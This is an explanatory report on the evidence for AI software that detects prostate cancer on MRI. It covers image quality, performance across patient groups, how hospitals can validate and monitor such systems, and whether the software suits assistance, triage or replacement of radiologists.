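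Lesion size had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 3.96, but the two figures use different units and are not directly comparable. For clinically significant cancers, Yilmaz and colleagues report associations with lesion size and the time between the two scans, but not with image quality. Large tumours may be visible even on a mediocre scan. If so, better images would help most with small cancers, which are more common in screening.

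The news site AuntMinnie describes an AI program, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, that automatically scores image quality. Its developers used nearly 12,500 consecutive prostate examinations performed at a single centre between 2014 and 2023. The program distinguished low-quality from high-quality images with an AUC of 0.99. AuntMinnie also reports that "across image quality thresholds", radiologists' accuracy rose from 77% to 85% and the AUC of a cancer detection model rose from 0.92 to 0.99.

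That wording suggests that accuracy rose as the researchers restricted the analysis to better scans. If so, the program would be useful in practice for prompting staff to repeat a poor scan before the man leaves the hospital. It would not have made any scan easier to read, and men with poor scans would still need a diagnosis. It is unknown whether the program works as well on other hospitals' scanners, and a program that scores scan quality could easily learn patterns specific to one centre.

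A hospital's radiologists can also score scan quality by hand using a standard system called PI-QUAL (Prostate Imaging Quality). In its second version, from 2024, they assess each type of image separately and then rate the whole scan as inadequate, acceptable or optimal. Yesil's "optimal" matches the top category, but Yesil does not name the scale behind the AUCs of 0.88 and 0.78, so a hospital cannot be sure that a scan it rates as acceptable would count as degraded in SCARLET-1.

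### Age and ethnicity

According to Yesil, differences in patients' age, ethnicity, cancer location and baseline risk changed the mean AUC by only 0.02. This is encouraging because a hospital can't choose its patients, although it can improve the quality of its images.

There is probably less evidence on ethnicity than on age. Only two American centres recorded ethnicity in the data for training and internal testing, and Hall reports that Saha and colleagues acknowledged that the groups in their subset analyses were small. In a group of 100 men of whom 17 have cancer, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.88 is about ±0.11, so a real difference of 0.05 between ethnic groups of that size would be easy to miss. Even if the average shift is 0.02, the shift in a single small group could be larger.

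The AI could miss more cancers in one group than in another even if its AUC were the same in both. For example, uniformly lower scores in one group would not change that group's AUC, but more of its cancers would fall below a shared threshold. A hospital should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity between groups at the threshold it will use.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, is assessing AI products for prostate MRI. NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) says a product may generalise poorly if its developers built and validated it with too few people from particular groups. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan of Queen Mary University of London called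 for evidence that these products work equitably across patient groups and NHS settings. SCARLET-1 provides some of this evidence for PI-CAI-2B, but a hospital with many Black or Asian patients would still be wise to check the product's performance locally.

### Tests of other AI systems

Until recently, hospitals had little evidence of how an AI system for detecting prostate cancer on MRI would perform outside the sites where it had been studied. Giganti and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 14 of the 17 studies that passed quality screening each used data from a single site and a single scanner manufacturer.

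In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, Giganti and colleagues tested Pi, a program that already had European regulatory certification. They developed it on the public PROSTATEx dataset and on scans from five British hospitals, 793 patients in all. The 252 patients in the validation group were scanned on six machines from two manufacturers, and 31% had clinically significant cancer. The researchers fixed the threshold, a risk score of 3.5, before the test, and a hospital should likewise fix its threshold before its own check.

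Pi's AUC of 0.91 does not show that it is better than PI-CAI-2B, whose three external results were all lower. The patients differed, and counting unbiopsied men as free of cancer probably raised Pi's AUC. The study also had too few patients to show whether Pi worked equally well at each hospital. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.05 for all 252 patients and about ±0.11 for an average site with 42 men and 13 cancers.

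A hospital that tests the AI on first-time and surveillance patients together could miss a weakness like the one Hall described in December, a lower AUC among men under surveillance. It could also mistake a difference between patients for a fault in its scanners.

### Testing on past patients

A hospital can test a system on men it has already scanned and treated, without affecting anyone's care. Many hospitals will be testing a commercial product rather than PI-CAI-2B. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, NICE supported the temporary use of five such products in October 2026 while researchers gather more evidence. The scope of NICE's assessment, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI*, limits it to products with UK regulatory approval. Approval does not show how a product will perform on a particular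 hospital's scanners, so these products need the same test.

The hospital should first write down which men it plans to use the system for, what threshold it will use or how it will choose one, and what result would count as a failure. If it decides these after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a reason to pass the system.

The hospital should then select consecutive patients, meaning every eligible man scanned between two dates. If staff pick cases from memory or from a teaching collection, they will get too many obvious tumours and too few of the ambiguous scans that cause most disagreements. A hospital that supplied training data to the developers should leave out the men whose scans they used, since the system may do better on images used to train it.

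Older scans allow more time for missed cancers to be found, but they may come from a scanner the hospital no longer uses. Scans from two or three years ago are a reasonable choice if the equipment has not changed. If it has, recent scans are more informative despite the shorter follow-up.

Two radiologists who have not seen the AI scores should then rate image quality with PI-QUAL. If they rate many scans as inadequate, the hospital should improve image quality first. Gas in the rectum and metal hip implants both distort diffusion-weighted images, and staff can often reduce the gas. Better scans would also help the radiologists, whether or not the hospital uses AI.

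Next, the hospital runs the system and records every score, the software version, and any scans the system could not process. SCARLET-1 excluded men with incomplete images, but a hospital should report how many of its own scans fail. Failure on 5% of scans would be a drawback even if the system's accuracy on the rest were excellent.

Besides testing the system on stored images, the hospital can run it on new scans for a few weeks as they arrive, with the output hidden from the doctors. This can reveal faults in daily use that a test on stored images does not show, such as a scanner labeling its images in an unexpected way, so that the software receives the wrong series. Hiding the output also keeps the scores from influencing who has a biopsy and so distorting the comparison.

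### Comparing the scores with the diagnoses

For men who had a biopsy, the hospital compares the scores with the pathology results. For the others, it can look for later PSA tests, repeat scans, biopsies and cancer registry entries. Leaving these men out would repeat the problem SCARLET-1 tried to avoid.

Some diagnoses will still be unknown, but the hospital can calculate how much they could change the system's sensitivity. Suppose it tests the system on 333 men. The system flags 90 of the 100 men with confirmed cancer, and another 110 men have a negative scan and no biopsy. If 3% of those 110 men have cancer, there are about three undiagnosed cancers. Sensitivity would be 87% (90 out of 103) if the system missed all three and 90% if it flagged them all. A rate of 7% may be more realistic where 30% of men have cancer. That would mean about eight undiagnosed cancers, and sensitivity could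 be as low as 83%.

The AI will probably give high scores to a few men whom the hospital's doctors sent home without a biopsy. Most of these scores will be false alarms, but some may point to missed cancers in men who are still alive and don't know they have the disease. Before the test, the hospital should decide who will review these scans and when to call a man back. It owes these patients a review, which would also supply some of the missing diagnoses.

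The comparison should include the hospital's own radiologists, whose original reports are already on file, because SCARLET-1's main test used an average over 62 readers from elsewhere. Verification bias favours the radiologists in this comparison, so if the AI system does slightly worse, that should not count heavily against it. The hospital can also check its radiologists against the PI-RADS committee's 2025 requirements. If far fewer than 40% of the lesions they scored 4 or higher proved to be cancer, they may be scoring lesions too high, or the biopsies may be missing the lesions.

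The hospital should report ROC and precision-recall curves, and break down the results by patient type (first-time patients or men under surveillance), scanner and image quality. Most of these groups will be small, so only large differences between them will be informative.

Finally, the hospital confirms or adjusts the threshold. If it makes an adjustment, it should choose the new threshold using one set of patients and measure sensitivity and specificity on another, for example by using older scans for the first step and more recent scans for the second. With 100 cancers, the ten with the lowest scores determine the threshold for 90% sensitivity, so the same threshold may give a different sensitivity in other patients.

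### How many men a hospital needs

The precision of the check depends mainly on the number of cancers. The table assumes that 30% of men have cancer and that the system has an AUC of 0.86. The last column gives the margin of error at a threshold where the system finds 90% of cancers.

| Men with cancer | Men without | 95% margin for AUC | 95% margin for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58 | ± 0.10 | ± 12 points |
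| 50 | 117 | ± 0.07 | ± 8 points |
| 100 | 233 | ± 0.05 | ± 6 points |
| 200 | 467 | ± 0.03 | ± 4 points |
| 400 | 933 | ± 0.02 | ± 3 points |

A test with 100 cancers is a sensible minimum. If the true AUC at a hospital were 0.78, the confidence interval would typically run from 0.72 to 0.84, so the hospital could tell that the system performed worse there than its PRIME average of 0.86. A test of this size would be too small to distinguish an AUC of 0.84 from one of 0.88. A hospital that scans 400 first-time patients a year would need about ten months of scans to reach 100 cancers.

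The number of men needed also depends on the pass mark. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the interval to be above 0.80. With 333 men, it would wrongly reject a system with a true AUC of 0.86 about one time in three. With 667 men, it would do so about one time in ten.

Screening programmes need far more men. At a prevalence of 4%, it would take 2,500 men to find 100 cancers, and the margin of error for the AUC would still be about 0.05, because the extra men without cancer add very little information. A new programme can't collect these results in advance, so it would have to rely on results from similar programmes at first and check its own as the cancers accumulate.

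A small hospital with 100 patients a year would need more than three years of scans. It could instead pool its data with neighbouring hospitals that use the same scanner model and scanning procedure. The hospitals should calculate the AUC within each hospital and average the results, since a pooled AUC would also compare men from different hospitals. The average would show how the system performs on those scanners, but it could hide a problem at one hospital. Each hospital could still check its own image quality and number of failed scans, which takes far fewer patients.

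### Monitoring for drift

A system that passes can later become less accurate even if its software stays the same, which researchers call drift. Huisman said in Radboud's release that "a one-time test is not enough" and that hospitals must keep monitoring performance as patients, MRI equipment and image quality change. Hall reports that Saha and colleagues warn that shifts in the mix of patients may affect performance in ways that "are not immediately apparent". In the release, Radboud also calls for the continuous evaluation to be independent, which would be difficult if a hospital relied on the vendor's reports.

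Sensitivity is the most important thing to monitor and one of the slowest to measure. The hospital with 400 patients a year has about 120 with cancer. If the system finds 75% of cancers at the chosen threshold, the hospital would need about 156 cancers, or almost 16 months of scans, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%. In that time, the system would miss about 16 more cancers than if its sensitivity had not fallen.

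The hospital can spot a problem sooner by tracking the share of men the system flags, because this doesn't require biopsy results. At a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 89%, the system would flag about 30% of this hospital's patients. The hospital scans roughly 100 patients a quarter, so the quarterly share would usually vary by chance between 21% and 39%. If it reached 45% in one quarter, that would justify checking the scans immediately. The hospital can track the average score, the PI-QUAL ratings and the number of failed scans in the same way.

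An unusual share may reflect a change in prevalence rather than in the system's accuracy. If family doctors began to order more PSA tests and the prevalence among referred men fell from 30% to 17%, the share flagged would drop from 30% to about 22% with no change in sensitivity or specificity. The hospital would still want to know about this, because the best threshold depends on prevalence.

When the vendor updates the software, the hospital can run the new version on the scans from its original check. The images and diagnoses are the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the update. A new scanner is harder to test because it has no old scans. The hospital could return to silent running until it has enough new cases to compare their scores with those from the old scanner.

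If doctors stop offering biopsies to men whom the AI clears, the cancers it misses will not appear in the hospital's records and its sensitivity will seem to rise. To prevent this, radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared scans without seeing the AI score, and offer a biopsy where they find something suspicious. At a prevalence of 30%, the strict threshold would leave about 11 cancers among every 100 men cleared, so careful reading of 100 scans a year would reveal several.

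## Which role the evidence supports: second reader, triage or replacement

A radiologist could look at PI-CAI-2B's output while reading a scan. The system could also decide the clear cases and pass the rest to radiologists, or read every scan alone. SCARLET-1 tested it alone, on past scans, so the results bear directly only on the last of these uses. Each use needs different evidence:

| Use | Who decides | What a study has to show |
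|---|---|---|
| Assistance | a radiologist who sees the AI output | radiologists do better with the output than without it |
| Triage | the AI system in clear cases, a radiologist in the rest | the combination misses no more cancers than radiologists do, and saves enough work to be worthwhile |
| Replacement | the AI system | the system does as well as the hospital's own radiologists, at the threshold and on the patients it will be used for |

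The evidence is strongest for assistance, especially for less experienced radiologists, although the gain is modest and a smaller study found none. Triage could bring larger benefits, but the evidence for it comes from simulations. The main trial that could justify replacement has no results yet. Most of the evidence on assistance and triage comes from PI-CAI-1 or commercial products, so a hospital can't assume it applies to PI-CAI-2B.

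### Assistance

The largest test of assistance is *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 61 readers from 17 countries the output of PI-CAI-1. The study included 780 men. The readers assessed scans from 360 of them, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer, and the researchers used data from the other 420 only to convert the AI scores to a scale of 1 to 10.

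Each reader assessed 60 scans twice, once with the AI output and once without. The sessions were four weeks apart to make readers less likely to remember the scans. The AI output was the patient's score and a map of suspicious areas laid over the T2-weighted image. In both sessions, readers also knew the patient's age, PSA level and prostate volume.

The table shows the results, with sensitivity and specificity at a PI-RADS cut-off of 3. The experts were the 34 readers who had read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and read more than 200 a year.

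| | Without AI | With AI | Gain for experts | Gain for non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Sensitivity | 94.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Specificity | 46.7% | 50.1% | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |

Among 1,000 men, 300 of them with cancer, these figures would mean about 10 missed cancers instead of 17, and 24 fewer false alarms. Non-experts with AI had a higher AUC than experts without it, though they still raised more false alarms. The larger gain for non-experts is plausible and matches earlier studies, but the comparison was exploratory and the confidence intervals overlap.

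Many readings changed in each direction with AI, which the averages don't show. Of the 3,660 pairs of readings, 278 were negative without AI and positive with it, and 330 were the reverse. Based on the percentages Twilt and colleagues report for each kind of change, I calculate that about 54 of the 278 upgraded readings and about 21 of the 330 downgraded ones were of men with cancer. So for every five cancers that readers caught only with AI, they missed about two that they had caught without it.

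Some of these changes would have happened without the AI, because radiologists sometimes score the same scan differently when they reread it weeks later. The study had no group that read twice without AI, so it can't separate the AI's effect from this inconsistency. The net improvement is more reliable than the number of changes, because inconsistency should both raise and lower accuracy, and the researchers varied which reading came first.

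PI-CAI-1 alone had an AUC of 0.947, higher than the readers achieved with its help, so on average they would have done better by adopting its scores. Twilt and colleagues suggest that more training might have helped, since readers had practised on only six examples. They also suggest that non-experts often followed the AI but kept their own false detections, for fear of missing a cancer.

SCARLET-1 does not show that radiologists should defer to the software. Three of the four hospitals in the study had supplied training scans for PI-CAI-1, and 84% of the test scans came from Siemens machines. In PRIME, at hospitals outside its training data, PI-CAI-2B had an AUC of 0.86, slightly below that of the unassisted readers in SCARLET-1. The patients were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a radiologist who deferred to the system at a hospital like those in PRIME might well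 do worse than one reading unassisted.

A weaker system can still be a useful second reader if it makes different mistakes from the radiologist. It is not known whether PI-CAI-2B does, because SCARLET-1 did not test radiologists working with it.

### A smaller study without a benefit

*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial Siemens program with six readers, from residents to experts. They read scans from 100 men, 26 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The AUC was 0.86 without AI and 0.87 with it. Sensitivity was 89% without AI and 87% with it, and specificity was 73% both times.

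The study was too small to contradict the larger one. With 26 cancers, the confidence interval for sensitivity with AI ran from 67 to 100%, so a gain of two or three percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The readers also saw the AI output immediately after scoring the scan themselves. They changed only 35 of 600 scores (6%), compared with 33% in the larger study. People may be reluctant to revise a judgment they have just made, and a radiologist who saw the output from the start might use it differently.

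The changes readers made after seeing the AI output were not encouraging. In 15 readings, they lowered a suspicious score, and in five of these the man had clinically significant cancer. In eight readings, they raised a negative score, and only one of those men had it. Residents made more than half of all the changes. One resident lowered a score from 3 to 2, which made the scan negative, but the biopsy found a grade group 3 cancer.

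This is consistent with over-reliance, although five readings are too few to estimate how often it happens. Over-reliance matters most for residents and other inexperienced readers, who stood to gain most in the larger study. A hospital that introduces such software could record the radiologist's score before and after they see the output, and check the downgraded scans first.

Neither study shows that assistance saves time. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, a 2025 review, predicts that software will speed up reporting by marking suspicious areas in advance. But Twilt and colleagues did not assess workflow efficiency, and a radiologist considering a second opinion on every scan may take longer. A hospital whose main problem is a shortage of radiologists would need evidence that the software saves time before buying it.

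### Triage

Triage reduces the number of scans that radiologists read. The AI system classifies a scan as negative if its score is below a lower threshold and positive if its score is above an upper one, and a radiologist reads the rest. According to UroToday, Saha's group has proposed this approach, with radiologists concentrating on the complex cases.

In the 2026 simulation, Twilt and colleagues set the two thresholds on 100 examinations and applied them to the 400 from the PI-CAI reader study. They used the AI system's result alone for 195 of the 400 and the 62 radiologists' existing readings for the other 205. The pathway had a sensitivity of 89.0% and a specificity of 69.2%, compared with 89.4% and 57.7% for radiologists reading all 400 examinations. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant.

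The next table scales the results for assistance and triage to a group of 1,000 men, 300 of whom have cancer. The two studies used different scans and readers, so the meaningful comparison is within each study.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Scans for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance study, without AI | 17 | 373 | 1,000 |
| Assistance study, with AI | 10 | 349 | 1,000 |
| Triage study, radiologists alone | 32 | 296 | 1,000 |
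| Triage study, AI and radiologists | 33 | 216 | about 510 |

AI assistance mainly reduced missed cancers, while triage reduced false alarms and the number of scans to read. A hospital with too few radiologists would probably prefer the triage result, if it held up in practice.

The men the system clears need particular attention because no radiologist looks at their scans. If a third of the men whose scans the system decided had cancer, as in the whole group, a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7% would leave a cleared man with about a 3% risk of cancer. Saha and colleagues assumed the same risk after a radiologist's negative reading. At a prevalence of 4%, the risk for a cleared man would be about 0.2%. On these figures, triage looks most attractive in screening, where most scans are clear and few cleared men would have cancer.

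There are several reasons to expect less in practice:

- The saving in time would be smaller than the saving in scans. The scans left for radiologists are the ambiguous ones, which take longer.
- A positive scan still needs someone to check the marked area before a targeted biopsy, since the system may have marked the wrong place. Most of the saving would therefore come from the scans that it clears.
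- Radiologists who know that the software has removed the easy cases may read differently. The simulation could not capture this, because it reused readings from before any triage.
- The researchers set the lower threshold on only 100 examinations. At another hospital it may clear more men with cancer, and nobody will notice at the time.

The last problem is the most serious for PI-CAI-2B, given how much its AUC varied between sites. The simulation provides little evidence about performance at unfamiliar hospitals, because it too relied mostly on patients from PI-CAI-1's training hospitals.

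A more cautious form of triage lets the software only rule cancer out. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (2025) tested this on 1,612 visits to three centres, some by men under active surveillance. The software cleared a scan only when its estimate of uncertainty was low. Radiologists would read the rest, including every scan the software found suspicious. The software would therefore make no positive calls by itself, but automating those saves little work.

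### Uncertain scans

Software can also help after a radiologist has scored a scan as PI-RADS 3. Many biopsies of men with this score find no significant cancer.

Carey, in *DL algorithm targeting prostate cancer demonstrates clinical impact* (2025), describes a study by Young Joon Lee and colleagues at two hospitals in Seoul. They enrolled 205 men who were about to have a targeted biopsy, and compared a commercial algorithm with the radiologists' clinical reports. The percentages in the article imply that 97 men had clinically significant cancer and 108 did not. (The article gives 108 as the number with cancer, but the percentages do not fit that reading.)

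| | Radiologists' reports | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| Specificity | 21.3% | 64.8% |
| Cancers missed | 1 of 97 | 12 of 97 |
| False alarms | 85 of 108 | 38 of 108 |

If biopsy decisions had been based on the algorithm alone, 47 men would have avoided an unnecessary biopsy, but 11 more cancers would have been missed. Many urologists would not accept missing one more cancer for about every four biopsies avoided. The comparison also doesn't show that the algorithm was better than the radiologists at distinguishing men with cancer from men without it. Men were included in the study because their MRI reports were suspicious, so the radiologists were almost certain to have high sensitivity and low specificity. The AUCs were close, at 0.79 for the algorithm and 0.77 for the radiologists.

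Lee and colleagues recommend a narrower use, with the algorithm changing the decision only for men the radiologist scored 3. According to Carey, this raised specificity significantly while maintaining sensitivity. That makes sense, since the algorithm could no longer overrule a radiologist who was fairly sure of a cancer. For lesions smaller than half a cubic centimetre, however, the algorithm's AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance, compared with 0.69 for the radiologists. The algorithm would therefore be a poor guide to a small lesion scored 3.

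A larger study appeared in *European Radiology* in October 2026. The available figures come from an announcement by the vendor, DeepHealth, in Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026). The researchers looked back at scans of 787 men in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, 380 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Combining the radiologist's assessment with the software would have reduced biopsies by 18.9%, with a sensitivity of 98.4%, or about six missed cancers.

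Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Clarity for PI-RADS 3 Assessments on Prostate MRI?* (2026), which introduces an interview with the radiologist Francesco Giganti about the findings, describes software that can move a score of 3 up or down. The outlet reports a reduction of nearly 19% in unnecessary biopsies, whereas the announcement reports that reduction for biopsies in general. If the figure refers to unnecessary biopsies, at most 77 of the 407 men without significant cancer would have avoided one. Almost half of the men in the study had significant cancer, far more than in ordinary diagnosis, so a typical clinic should expect different numbers.

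Sushentsev and colleagues tested a program that combines the radiologist's PI-RADS score with PSA density and an AI risk score. It would have avoided 28 of the 137 biopsies performed, about a fifth, and missed one of 79 significant cancers.

The agreement between these studies is encouraging, but all of them calculated what would have happened if doctors had followed the software. None tracked men who went without a biopsy because of its results. The approach also requires a radiologist to read the scan first, so it would reduce work for urologists and pathologists more than for radiologists.

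### Replacement

SCARLET-1 is stronger evidence on autonomous reading than the 2024 study because it tested the system at new hospitals and in screening. But a hospital would need more than a good AUC on stored scans before letting the system read alone. At the strict threshold, the system would still miss too many cancers in ordinary diagnosis.

Besides detecting cancer, a radiologist may report whether a tumour has grown beyond the prostate, whether nearby lymph nodes look abnormal and whether the images are good enough to interpret. PI-CAI-2B produces a map and a score for clinically significant cancer, so someone would still have to make those other assessments.

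Saha and colleagues, quoted by Hall, see a possible role for AI "particularly where subspecialty expertise is limited". At such hospitals, the alternative to AI may be an inexperienced reader or a long wait rather than an expert. But these hospitals may also have poorer images, on which the system did markedly worse, and would have nobody on hand to recognise its mistakes. The evidence for giving inexperienced radiologists the software as an aid is much stronger than the evidence for replacing them with it.

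Twilt and colleagues say the obstacles to stand-alone systems are a lack of prospective evidence, ethical concerns and regulatory challenges. They suggest starting with patients whom the system classifies with high confidence, and having a multidisciplinary team review cases before any biopsy. Doctors would still be responsible for deciding on a biopsy, but the team might never see a man whom the system wrongly cleared.

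Even a system that detected cancer as well as radiologists might not improve men's health. In Radboud's release, as published by ZorgKrant.nl, Huisman says the study does not prove that using AI in daily care improves patients' outcomes. A study of outcomes would have to follow men after the scan and count delayed diagnoses, biopsy complications and unnecessary treatment.

### PARADIGM and other prospective studies

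A prospective study enrols men before their scans and sets the rules in advance. The most important one for judging whether AI could replace radiologists is PARADIGM, led from University College London. The UK Health Research Authority's *PARADIGM* page describes it as the first prospective, international study to test whether AI is non-inferior to radiologists at detecting significant prostate cancer in the same patients. It will include 500 men with suspected cancer who have never had a biopsy.

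In the trial described in the abstract *AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist and an AI algorithm first report each scan without knowing the other's result. The radiologist then sees the AI report and writes a merged report, and can overrule the AI for safety. Men have targeted biopsies of the suspicious areas that either reader found. The main outcome is the proportion of men with clinically significant cancer, and the researchers will also count grade group 1 cancers and analyse costs.

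This design avoids much of the verification bias in SCARLET-1. If the AI system marks an area that the radiologist considered normal, a biopsy can show which of them was right. However, an area might not be biopsied if radiologists overrule the AI system, so the benefit depends largely on how often they do so. According to Syfrah, a website that copies trial registry entries, about 30% of men will have no suspicious area and a low risk, and will not have a biopsy, so some cancers will remain undetected. But a cancer that both readers missed counts against both equally and does not change the difference between them.

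Testing both readers on the same men also makes the trial much more precise. Suppose each finds 140 cancers among the 500 men, 130 of which are the same. Each has then found ten that the other missed. When these two numbers are equal, the standard error of the difference in detection rates is

√(b + c) / n

where b and c are the numbers of cancers found by only one reader and n is the number of men. Here it is √20 / 500, or 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.8 points. If the researchers had instead assigned 250 men to each reader, the interval would be about ±8 points, too wide to rule out an important difference.

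In PARADIGM, both a radiologist and the AI system read every man's scan, so the study can show how many cancers the AI would have found alone. That is the main evidence missing from the case for replacement. PARADIGM will not show what happens when no radiologist reads the scan. The algorithm may not be PI-CAI-2B, since the Health Research Authority describes it only as "best-in-class". In *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation*, Kasivisvanathan, the chief investigator, says the study is "not about replacing radiologists" but about how AI might be integrated safely.

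The abstract gives October 2026 as the planned start of recruitment and reports that 81 centres in 25 countries had expressed interest, with their scans undergoing quality checks. Syfrah gives the same start date but still lists the trial as not yet recruiting, as does Tundra Space's older copy of the registry entry, *Prostate MRI Analysis by Radiologists and Artificial Intelligence*. The investigators plan to enrol men over 18 months, so enrolment would last until spring 2028 even if it started on time.

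*Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* describes a smaller project in which researchers ran an algorithm on scans as they arrived at a single institution, starting with 58 patients in April 2024 and later adding 35. The median processing time was 33 seconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle in a working clinic. A group this small, however, provides little evidence about missed cancers.

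### What regulators have cleared

Hospitals can already buy AI software for prostate MRI, mainly as an aid to radiologists. Pi has a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The chief technology officer of Lucida Medical, which makes Pi, said in Hospital Times' *AI matches radiologists in detecting prostate cancer in NHS-backed study* that the company developed it to "assist radiologists" by outlining lesions and calculating risk scores. Ponsiglione and colleagues tested a Siemens program, also CE-marked, in the same supporting role.

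Pi did well in a stand-alone comparison with radiologists, but that result does not change what its clearance covers. A hospital that let Pi clear scans without a radiologist would be using it differently from how Lucida describes. Before trying triage, a hospital should check that the product's intended use includes it.

Clearance also does not guarantee that a product works well for every patient. Saha and colleagues, quoted by Hall, call for local checks, especially where a system was cleared after strong results in "narrow validation settings". Hall described a later version of the Siemens program as weaker among men under surveillance. Its AUC was 0.71 in that group, compared with 0.83 among men who had never had a biopsy and 0.82 among those with an earlier negative biopsy. Its specificity in the surveillance group was as low as 32%, and across all the men it was less specific than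 unassisted readers.

PI-CAI-2B is at an earlier stage than these products. Radboud says "the AI systems" are not yet available in clinical practice, which appears to be true of the system in SCARLET-1 but cannot be true of all prostate MRI software. A hospital with the right technical staff can run the released network on past scans for research, but to use it in patients' care, it would normally need a version for which a manufacturer had obtained regulatory approval.
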